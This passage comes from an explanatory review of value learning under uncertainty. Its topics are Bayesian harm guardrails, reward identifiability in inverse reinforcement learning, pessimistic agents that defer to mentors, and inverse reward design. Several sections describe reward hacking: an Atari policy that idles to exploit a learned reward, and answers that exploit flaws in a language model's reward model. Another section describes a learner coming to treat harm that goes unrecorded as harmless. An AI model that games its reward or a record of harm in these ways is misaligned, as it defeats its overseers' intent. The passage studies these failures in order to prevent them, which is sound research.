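In the middle of the range, the α-set did no better overall than the plain posterior average. In some settings it had more deaths and less reward, and in others the reverse. The rule takes the worst case only within the set, so if the set is too small, it can be less cautious than averaging. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 0.3 and predicts a 1% risk, while seven others have 0.1 each and predict a 50% risk. With α at 0.3, the set contains only the leading hypothesis, because 0.1/0.4 is 0.25, which is below α. The guardrail therefore estimates the risk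 at 1%, while the posterior average is 35%.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the smallest, most cautious values of α. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a 99% guarantee requires α below 0.0000098, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. In a separate test, with arms pulled at random and no explosions, estimates made with larger values of α still overestimated the true risk far more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true risk of one half, these estimates were usually too low. The good overall result came from less dangerous arms, where an error matters less.

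So the experiment supports the argument's claim about safety better than its claim about usefulness. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's earlier work on a pessimistic agent.

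### A prior of zero means a floor of zero

The floor is a multiple of the truth's prior, so it gives no protection if the learner never considered the truth. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two biased ones. Similarly, a household robot might consider only two hypotheses, "the owner prefers tea" and "the owner prefers coffee", and allow for 30% wrong answers, even though the owner likes both equally and chooses at random.

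Each choice multiplies the odds that the owner prefers the chosen drink by 7/3. Once the owner has chosen tea 14 more times than coffee, an ordinary gap after about 200 choices, the robot gives "prefers coffee" a probability below 0.00001. If the choices go on for long enough, coffee will lead by 14, then tea again, and so on indefinitely. The robot will therefore be almost certain of each hypothesis at different times, although both are false.

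The tray example has a subtler version of this problem because its two weights are continuous. A smooth prior gives every exact pair of weights, including the true one, a probability of zero. The floor applies to hypotheses that can be listed, each with its own prior, so the robot would have to use a grid. With steps of 0.01, the grid has 40,401 pairs, and at a 10% error rate, eliminating one takes seven net contradictions instead of six. But the true weights will usually lie between grid points, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The damage is probably small if the nearest pair predicts the owner's answers almost as well as the true weights would.

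A designer can make the prior much broader, which makes it much more plausible that the truth is included. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies an agent with a universal Bayesian prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing look risky. The paper proves that the agent's own optimizing won't trigger any event with a simple enough description before a mentor has triggered it. However, nobody can compute with this prior exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

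### The wrong error rate

In the proof, T(z) cancels only because the true hypothesis assigns the owner's answers their real probabilities. A hypothesis therefore has to be right about how the owner answers as well as what the owner wants.

With two equally likely hypotheses and a δ of 1%, the floor is 0.005. A robot that assumes a 1% error rate puts the true hypothesis below this floor once the owner has given two more wrong answers than right ones. If the owner's real error rate is 30%, the chance that this ever happens is (3/7)^2, or 18%, instead of at most 1%. A robot that assumed the correct rate would cross the floor only after seven more wrong answers than right ones, which has about a 0.3% chance of ever happening.

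Assuming too high an error rate makes it less likely that the true hypothesis will be ruled out, but it slows learning. The exponential preference formula has a similar effect when two options have nearly equal rewards. Under that formula, the owner would have to choose the long tray route 44 times in a row to push the probability of the speed-first pair below one in 100,000, compared with six times under a flat 10% error rate. The owner gives the same answers in both cases, so the assumed error model can matter more than the threshold.

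Repeated errors are more dangerous than independent ones. If the owner can't see the vase and the robot treats the resulting errors as independent mistakes that happen 10% of the time, six questions that depend on the vase can be enough to eliminate the true weights. A hypothesis that combined the true weights with the blind spot would survive, but a designer has to include it in advance. No threshold can separate hypotheses that predict the same evidence. For example, a hypothesis about harm and one about recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate.

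### Finding the improbable hypotheses

The bandit's 1,024 hypotheses were few enough to update exactly, but ten weights on the robot's grid would give about 10^23. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a co-author expects readers to object that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle, a system that supplies the posteriors and harm estimates, and agrees with that objection.

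Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate posteriors quickly, but they warn that approximating the α-set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. For example, a learner that draws 10,000 hypotheses at random according to their probabilities has about a 90% chance of missing one with a posterior of 0.00001. The missed hypothesis does not affect the decision, even though the evidence never lowered its probability below the threshold. An agent that proposes actions might also learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

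A more recent guardrail, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), avoids the search by using only the posterior average, or a trained estimate of it. It withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with giving no answer. This makes averaging more sensitive to improbable hypotheses when giving no answer is very safe. Suppose the risk from giving no answer is 0.01%, and a hypothesis with 1% probability predicts certain harm from an answer. The average risk rises to only about 1%, which would pass a 10% cut-off, but the odds of harm rise a hundredfold. If the hypothesis had a probability of 0.001%, the odds would rise by only about a tenth, and the guardrail would probably release the answer. An α-set with a low enough threshold would still include that hypothesis.

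Bengio, Richardson and their co-authors describe the exact posterior as intractable in general. They also leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to identify the hazards that matter, even with the exact posterior.

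## What evidence cannot settle

A learner can fail to find out what a person wants even with the exact posterior and unlimited data. If two value hypotheses predict the same behaviour, no evidence can distinguish them. And if the hypothesis space doesn't include the person's real values, the learner can only find the wrong hypothesis that best fits the evidence.

### Every reward that fits

Any constant reward fits whatever a person does, just as the all-zero reward does. Ng and Russell dealt with such ties by choosing one of the rewards that fit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep them all instead. Their feasible reward set contains every reward function, with values between -1 and 1, that makes the person's behaviour optimal. A reward belongs to the set if the person could never have done better by switching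 to another action once and then carrying on as before. Every such reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − average V(next state) − penalty(s, a),

where V assigns a value to each state s, and the penalty is zero for actions the person takes and zero or more for actions they avoid.

The formula shows how little behaviour reveals about the reward. In a house with 20 possible situations and four actions in each, the reward at any step is a list of 80 numbers. If the owner always takes the same action in a given situation, the learner can choose 20 values and 60 penalties, which is also 80 numbers. Complete knowledge of the owner's behaviour fixes none of them and shows only that the 60 penalties aren't negative.

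Designers often narrow the feasible set with an extra assumption, such as that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action. Metelli and colleagues show that this can make elimination sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose a drinks machine has one button that gives tea 51% of the time and coffee otherwise, and another that gives each half the time. Someone who presses the first button must like tea at least as much as coffee. But a learner that mismeasures the first button as giving tea 49% of the time will conclude that they like coffee at least as much as tea. The two feasible sets stay a fixed distance apart however small the measurement error is. Without the extra assumption, a small error changes the set only slightly, because the learner can also suppose that the person slightly enjoys pressing the first button.

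A learner that cannot gather more records may be unable to determine the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work that instead finds the smallest learnable set containing the feasible set and the largest learnable set inside it. To avoid ruling out the true reward, the learner should eliminate only rewards outside the first of these sets.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Some of these ties don't matter. Amin and colleagues call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, whatever task reward is added. They prove that this holds exactly when the two rewards differ by a constant. Adding the same number to every state changes every plan's score equally, so the best plan stays the best. If the difference isn't constant, there are states A and B where A's reward minus B's is larger under one hypothesis than under the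 other. Adding a task reward to B that lies between those two amounts can then make the hypotheses predict opposite choices.

If all tasks last equally long, giving a robot an extra point per minute doesn't change which behavior is best. But if the robot can finish tidying a room and earn nothing afterwards, the extra point gives it a reason to keep working after the room is tidy.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) offer a general test, by which an ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Most kinds of data leave only harmless ambiguity when the purpose is to find the best behaviour in the environment where the learning took place.

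Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only an order. An owner may rank "fast, vase intact" above "slow, vase intact", and that above "fast, vase broken". That ranking doesn't settle whether saving time is worth a 10% chance of breaking the vase. An owner who makes mistakes can reveal more. Under the exponential preference formula, an owner who picks the long tray route 58% of the time must value it about 0.32 more than the short one, while one who always picks it could value it more by any amount. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring values from mistakes works only with unlimited data and errors that follow the formula exactly.

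### Moving house

An ambiguity that does no harm in one house can be disastrous in another. Suppose the short route past the vase breaks it one time in ten, and consider two hypotheses about the owner:

| Hypothesis | Vase survives | Vase breaks | Average, 10% breakages | Average, 50% breakages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the vase intact | 0 | -10 | -1 | -5 |
| Wants the vase broken | -2 | 8 | -1 | 3 |

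In the first house, both hypotheses give the short route an average reward of -1, so they predict the same behaviour from the owner. The family then moves to a house with a narrower hallway, where taking the short route breaks the vase half the time. A robot that had settled on the second hypothesis would now seek out the short route.

Skalse and colleagues consider a new environment in which the chances of some actions' outcomes have changed. They prove that, for any average rewards assigned to those actions, some reward function fits all the behaviour in the old environment and produces exactly those averages in the new one. The result covers demonstrators who choose perfectly and the standard kinds of noisy ones, provided the reward can depend on an action's outcome.

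Some hypotheses about a reward still fit the evidence equally well after the robot moves to a new environment. For example, two rewards might differ only in that one adds points when the robot enters the kitchen and takes them away when it leaves. Such additions, known as potential shaping, don't change which behaviour is best in any environment, as long as the discount rate (how much less later rewards count) stays the same.

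The robot can break the harmful tie by asking whether the owner would rather have an intact vase or a broken one. An unlimited number of noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour would determine the reward of everything that can happen in a given environment, but not of things that can't happen there. For example, comparisons made in a bungalow provide no evidence about the reward of falling downstairs.

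Watching the owner in both houses also works. If the robot can infer the averages of -1 and -5, it has two equations:

0.9 × intact + 0.1 × broken = -1

0.5 × intact + 0.5 × broken = -5

The only solution is 0 for an intact vase and -10 for a broken one. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward learned from environments that differ in this way is guaranteed to transfer to new ones, even if those environments don't identify the reward completely.

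### Values or biases

All of this assumes that the learner knows how people turn their values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Their learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Here are four pairs that fit the owner who chose the long tray route:

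| How the owner chooses | What the owner wants | What a robot serving that reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option they like most | Care first: (0.3, 0.8) | Takes the long route |
| Picks the option they like least | The reverse: (-0.3, -0.8) | Goes past the vase |
| Follows a fixed habit | Nothing: (0, 0) | Anything |
| Picks the best immediate reward | To do whatever they in fact do | Copies the owner |

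Any reward function is consistent with a person's observed behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning an account of how the person turns rewards into actions. The robot therefore can't rule out any reward function from behavior alone. Whatever it does, under at least one of these reward functions it will fall short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

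Preferring simple explanations does not settle which pair is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must reproduce the owner's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last two pairs in the table add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the simplest possible. The second pair differs from the first by two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first.

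"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also argues, without a full proof, that the sensible account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones. The sensible account has to specify the size of every bias, which may vary from case to case. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is irrational, so a sensible account contains judgements that don't come from the behaviour.

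A simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the sensible pair takes 20 more bits to describe than a degenerate one, it starts out about a million times less probable. The two predict the same behaviour, so observing behaviour never changes that ratio. A low enough threshold would keep the sensible pair in the α-set, but it would keep the reversed pair too.

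### How much to assume about people

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards, with enough data, will settle the rest. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

The household robot has assumed all along that people are right more often than wrong. Without that assumption, it couldn't distinguish an owner with weights (0.3, 0.8) who answers wrongly 10% of the time from one with weights (-0.3, -0.8) who answers wrongly 90% of the time, because both give the same answers. Hardly anyone would object to the assumption, although no record of the owner's choices could support it. But to distinguish an owner who can't see the vase from one who doesn't mind losing it, the robot needs a more specific assumption about what people can see from an armchair.

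Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls, either because she wants his money and thinks her cards will win, or because she wants to flatter him and thinks they will lose. Her algorithm could show which motive she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. But this works only if the parts of the algorithm represent what they appear to represent, which is much harder to check in a brain than in labelled code.

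The assumptions also have to be accurate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a very slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the assumption that people choose optimally tolerates no misspecification, while the assumption that they choose noisily, making worse errors less often, tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even noisy models fail if the learner is wrong about the person's discount rate or how likely their actions are to lead to each outcome. For example, a learner that thinks the short route breaks the vase 10% of the time, when the real figure is 50%, can misjudge how much the person cares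 about the vase.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When a person is slightly mistaken about the goal, or is either more or less consistent than the learner assumes, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour does. For example, an owner who is twice as consistent as expected looks the same to the learner as one whose weights are twice as large. These results are compatible because this paper's guarantee covers only people whose behaviour follows exactly from some reward close to their real one. A person with a blind spot about vases may not fit that description. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the person's behaviour stays fixed while the learner watches, and infers rewards from someone who is still learning.

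### Harm and the record of harm

In the cases so far, the evidence supports the true hypothesis and a false one equally. It can also favour the false one, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. Suppose the robot's data include a label for harm from a camera pointed at the vase. One hypothesis is that the label means "harm occurred", and the other is that it means "harm was recorded". While the camera works, both hypotheses predict the same labels, so 200 days of data do not change the odds between them.

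On day 201, the vase falls while a curtain covers the camera, and the label reads "no harm". If "harm occurred" gave that label a 1% chance and "harm was recorded" gave it 99%, the odds against "harm occurred", the true meaning, grow by a factor of 99. After three such accidents, the factor is 970,299, and the robot is nearly certain that breaking things behind a curtain is harmless. The lower bound on the true hypothesis's posterior probability doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the true hypothesis generated the data, and these data came from the recording process.

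Bengio and colleagues offer a partial defence. Until the record first fails, an α-set with a very low threshold will almost certainly contain both hypotheses. If "harm occurred" also counts tampering with the record as harm, a cautious system can try to avoid the first act of tampering. This defence doesn't help with curtains that fall by accident, and it no longer works after the first failure. A designer could also add a third hypothesis, "harm occurred, but a covered camera misses it". It predicts the same labels as "harm was recorded", so the accidents wouldn't count against it. The robot would still be uncertain, but it wouldn't rule out the right meaning of harm.

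### When the truth was never a candidate

Suppose the owner also cares about noise, which the robot can't measure. By day, the owner prefers the long tray route. At night that route passes a sleeping baby, so the owner prefers the short one. Each route has the same speed and care scores at both times, so no single pair of weights can explain both of these clear preferences.

A version space shows that something is wrong. If the owner chooses one route by day and the other at night, only the weights that make the two routes exactly equal remain. Opposite answers about the table settings as well would leave only (0, 0). If the learner requires a clear preference instead of allowing ties, the version space is empty. Either result is a warning, although a distracted owner could also cause it.

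A posterior gives no such warning. Suppose the robot compares the care-first weights with the speed-first weights and assumes a 10% error rate. The owner answers 100 questions about the two routes, 60 by day and 40 at night. The care-first weights match 20 more answers than the speed-first weights, and each of those multiplies the odds by nine, so the robot favours them by about 12 billion billion to one. It will carry the tray past the baby with almost no doubt. Bengio and colleagues state the general rule that, for independent observations, if the truth is missing, all the probability goes to the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to it, as measured by relative entropy. The robot settles on the care-first weights because they are less wrong, whereas it kept switching between hypotheses when an owner liked tea and coffee equally, because both were equally wrong.

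### Noticing that something is missing

The posterior doesn't reveal the problem because it only compares hypotheses with each other. The robot should also check whether the most probable hypothesis predicts the answers well. With a 10% error rate, the care-first weights should contradict about 10 of the 100 answers, but they contradict 40. If the weights were correct, the chance of 40 or more contradictions would be less than one in a hundred trillion.

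Andreea Bobu and colleagues built this idea into a robot arm that learned from demonstrations and physical corrections. The arm estimated how well any of its hypotheses could explain what the person did, and learned less from input that none of them explained. The household robot can similarly estimate the error rate instead of assuming it. If the estimate is 40%, each net answer multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of nine, and 20 of them give odds of about 3,300 to one. Those odds are still far too high, but the 40% error rate is a reason to investigate.

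The rate of contradictions alone doesn't show whether the owner is careless or the robot is missing something, but their timing can, since all 40 came at night. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes correcting misaligned rewards by asking people for targeted explanations. Here, asking the owner once why their choice changes after dark might be enough.

Once the robot knows about the noise, it can add a third weight. It then has to test the new hypotheses against the old answers, so it must have stored each answer with its time or noise level. A learner that stored only an ellipsoid or a set of surviving weights has to start again.

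Adding features and possible biases makes the hypothesis space more likely to contain the truth, but more false hypotheses will also fit the same behaviour. Allowing every reward and every planner guarantees that the truth is included, but brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It therefore makes sense to add hypotheses when the existing ones fail, and to choose ones that address the failure.

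### Extending a concept when the world changes

Armstrong later worked on concept extrapolation, his term for what a learner should do when its old concepts stop fitting the world. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes a system that earns reward for images of happy people. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". Once the system can change the text, the word and the expression no longer have to match, and the old reward could refer to either.

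The system should generate several candidate rules, one for faces and one for text, instead of keeping whichever rule it happened to learn. It can use new unlabeled data to find where to split that rule. Armstrong's example is a classifier trained on images of one digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. Any curve in either digit is enough to tell these images apart, so hundreds of rules are possible. But if the classifier then sees many images of a zero above a one, it has reason to consider two rules in particular, one for the top digit and one for the bottom.

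Armstrong reports that fairly standard training methods can do this for images. Concepts like flourishing or equality are very different from images, and he thinks experiments are needed to show how well the approach will extend to them. He also believes, but has not proved, that a system trained on videos of happy people could find the hypothesis that real people's happiness matters without much difficulty. The hypothesis that only the videos matter will always fit the training data best, but he expects designers could rule it out fairly easily, leaving real happiness as the strongest remaining candidate.

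The system might combine several candidates by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 for text and 0.01 for faces, and another scores 10 for each. Adding the raw scores favours the first plan, by 100.01 to 20. Adding natural logarithms favours the second, by 4.6 to 0, because a near-zero score on either candidate sharply lowers the total. Armstrong calls this sort of combination a placeholder. It fails when one candidate is the reverse of another, as with the reversed rewards in his earlier paper, because no plan can do well on both. He proposes ignoring candidates that reverse a value for no apparent reason, unless something in the person's behaviour hints at the change, which is another assumption about people, though probably a good one.

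Extrapolation may have no single right answer. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) argues that people don't have one unchanging reward function, because small changes in context alter which values apply. Someone may think it fine to leave parties early, but not their sister's bachelorette party. A designer can add exceptions like this one, but can't list every detail that might matter. If this is right, no space of fixed reward functions contains a correct description of a person's values, and a person can give two conflicting answers without being mistaken in either. A learner that deletes hypotheses after each answer would let an old preference permanently limit what it can infer about the person's current ones.

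## Acting while several value hypotheses remain

A robot usually has to act before it knows exactly what its owner wants. Keeping a hypothesis open protects the owner only if that hypothesis can change what the robot does.

Suppose the household robot is clearing out the attic and finds a pile of old paper. It could burn the paper, box it up or leave the attic alone. Under the most probable hypothesis, the owner badly wants the space and cares nothing for the paper. Under the second most probable, the owner wants the space a little less. The robot also assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that the owner treasures the family letters in the pile.

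| Action | Badly wants space (0.60) | Wants space (0.39) | Treasures letters (0.01) | Average | Worst case, all three | Largest regret | Worst case, top 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: burn the paper | 10 | 8 | -200 | 7.12 | -200 | 205 | 8 |
| B: box it up | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.99 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot maximizes the average reward, weighted by probability, it burns the paper. It has not ruled out the letters hypothesis, but assigns it less than the roughly 1.5% probability needed to change the decision.

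A robot that looks at the worst case over all three hypotheses boxes the paper, because boxing's lowest reward is 5 and every other action's lowest reward is worse. A robot that uses minimax regret also boxes it. Regret is the gap between an action's reward and the best reward available under the same hypothesis. Burning the paper could give the owner 205 less reward than boxing it, while boxing it could give at most 4 less than burning it.

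The last column shows the worst case over only the most probable hypotheses, added from most to least probable until they cover more than 95% of the probability. The two hypotheses about space cover 99%, so the letters hypothesis is excluded and the robot burns the paper again. A robot can therefore burn the letters even if it keeps the right hypothesis and plans for the worst case.

### The pessimistic agent

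The rule in the last column comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their hypotheses are models of the whole world, including the rewards the agent will receive, so each one covers facts as well as values. A number β (beta) sets how much of the posterior the agent takes into account. The agent then follows a pessimistic policy, the one with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models in that set. In the attic, it burns the paper if β is 0.95 and boxes it if β is 0.99 or more. (An α-set would include the letters hypothesis for any α up to 0.01.)

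Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent might never learn that a harmless action is harmless. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor. For example, suppose the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with 15% probability. It also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

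Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

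Their main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened before, the agent probably won't be the one to cause it for the first time if β is close enough to 1. Suppose nobody has ever burned a family letter. The true model of the world has a twin that is identical until somebody burns one, after which every reward is zero forever. Until that happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the odds between them. By the share-price argument given earlier, the true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the same holds for the twin's. With β high enough, the twin always stays in the agent's set. Any plan that burns a letter right away has zero value under the twin, so the agent chooses a different plan or leaves the decision to the mentor.

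Being unable to separate two hypotheses with evidence is a serious problem elsewhere in value learning, but it is useful here. The designers don't have to list the disasters they want to avoid, or even be able to recognize them. But the proof covers all new events alike, so the agent is discouraged from producing the first cure for a disease as much as from burning the first letter. The mentor can also still set a bad precedent.

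The required β is extreme. The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (the twin's prior probability).

If the twin's prior is one in a million, keeping this below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. With a β of 0.95, the formula gives 50,000, which provides no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control would first raise the true model's probability, and the twin's along with it.

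The theorem also assumes that the set of candidates contains both the true model and the twin. Including the twin requires a program that can detect the event within the computing limits that define the set. The results about the mentor also assume that the mentor's policy is among the agent's candidates and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. Even then, there is no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Nobody could run the agent except with very simple models, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

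### Asking with the leftover probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies pessimism to a system that only copies a person. The system's hypotheses are models of what the person would do, and it uses only those in an α-set. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

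Suppose two models of the owner remain. Under one, the owner takes the long tray route 90% of the time and the short route 10% of the time. Under the other, the figures are 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the long route 60% of the time, takes the short route 10% of the time, and asks the remaining 30% of the time. This extends the unanimity rule to people who don't always make the same choice. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it without asking.

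Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. The imitator asks the person less and less often. The proof doesn't require practice runs in an environment that resets after each mistake.

In an example of the method, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each request involves four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The travel agent makes each choice with a fixed probability that the imitator has to learn, and there are 531,441 possible models. A client leaves once the evidence is 100 to 1 that somebody is using the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client ever left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Requests arrive on only three steps in eight, so it asked for help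 on about 4% of requests.

That is a small drawback, though half a million models is a tiny hypothesis space compared with everything a real travel agent might do. An imitator also isn't designed to improve on the person it copies, so if the mentor chooses by flipping a coin, the imitator learns to choose at random too.

### Lava that nobody mentioned

Simpler experiments in acting on uncertain rewards came before this theory. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants rather than as the definition of it. The evidence applies only to the setting the designer had in mind.

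In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. On those maps, a reward that penalizes lava, one that ignores it and one that favours it all lead to the same behaviour. The robot should therefore treat her silence about lava as no evidence about lava. The formula is

probability of the written reward ∝ exp(b × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

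where b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this gives a posterior over the true reward. The posterior is narrow for dirt and grass but wide for lava, and the worst-case planner described earlier then keeps away from lava. In the same way, an instruction to clear the attic, written by someone thinking of cardboard boxes, is hardly any evidence about letters.

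A robot that took Alice's reward literally drove across lava when that was the shortest way, while a robot using inverse reward design went around it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, one matching grass and the other matching the target. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava well when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier's labels weren't a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so the robot had to find weights that matched the resulting behaviour and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

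The planner worked more reliably when it took the worst case separately for each step instead of once for the whole route. A worst case for the whole route works only if a single sampled reward function gives low reward to every dangerous kind of terrain. When the worst case is taken at each step, a different sample can give low reward to each kind, but the robot becomes more cautious.

All of this depends on Alice's reward having worked well in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies cases where the written reward is bad from the start. For example, a reward for average speed in traffic can lead cars to block a motorway slip road. People compare the behaviour this reward produces with that of a safe reference policy, and the method learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for whatever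 they reject. On a set of tasks designed to provoke such failures, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. So when people are available to make these comparisons, correcting the reward may be better than planning around its worst case.

### The player who never released the ball

In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) used uncertainty about rewards to check policies rather than to choose them. They inferred rewards for Atari games from comparisons between 12 demonstrations, without showing the learner any game scores. They could draw 100,000 reward functions from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop because they fixed all of a neural network except the 65 weights in its last layer.

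To evaluate a policy, they calculated its total reward under each of these functions and took the 5th percentile, which is the level that the policy reaches or exceeds under 95% of the posterior.

In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Brown and Niekum suspected that the learned reward functions gave a little reward for every moment that passed, so they tested a policy that never released the ball and idled for 99,994 moves until the game timed out. Its real score was zero, but its average reward under the posterior was 6,256, by far the highest of the policies they tested. Its 5th percentile was the lowest, at -135. A barely trained policy with a real score of about 2 had an average of only 0.8 but a 5th percentile of -1.7. The policy with the highest real score, about 420, also had the highest 5th percentile.

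Averaging would have picked the idle policy, but the percentile showed that it was risky. The percentile isn't always such a good guide, though. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) repeated the test and again found that the idle policy had a high average and a poor 5th percentile. But the policy trained on the most probable reward looked even riskier, although that kind of policy had played best in the 2019 results. Brown and Niekum also found the posterior less useful for ranking policies in some other games.

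Like the top 95% rule, the percentile can miss a disaster that has a low probability. In the attic, burning the paper is disastrous under only 1% of the posterior, so its 5th percentile is 8, which makes it look safe.

### Pessimistic scores for language models

Much of the recent work applies pessimism to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to how much people are likely to prefer them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging and the worst case are two ends of a single formula. If r is the reward under a hypothesis, an action's cautious score is

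−k × ln(average of e^(−r/k)),

where the average is weighted by probability. A very large k gives the ordinary average, and as k approaches zero the score approaches the worst case. Burning the attic paper scores 6.89 with k = 1,000 and 2.35 with k = 100, while boxing it scores 5.99 both times. Somewhere in between, the letters hypothesis starts to matter.

A common shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. This matches the formula if the rewards follow a bell curve, but rewards that include a small chance of disaster don't. With k = 0.5, the shortcut gives burning the paper a score of -427, although no hypothesis puts it below -200. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default, because a handful of reward models isn't enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance is typically off by about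 70%.

Pessimism has produced clear gains when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The more answers it generates, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score.

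They tested this on a language model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, choosing the best of 512 answers with the reward model alone gave 71.5% accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, which has harder and mostly non-mathematical problems, accuracy with the reward model alone fell to 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised it to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%.

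The last result suggests that the reward model was doing more harm than good on those problems, and that staying close to familiar answers limited the harm. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking answers in the required format. The penalty also lowers the ranking of answers that are unusual because they are better, just as the lava robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

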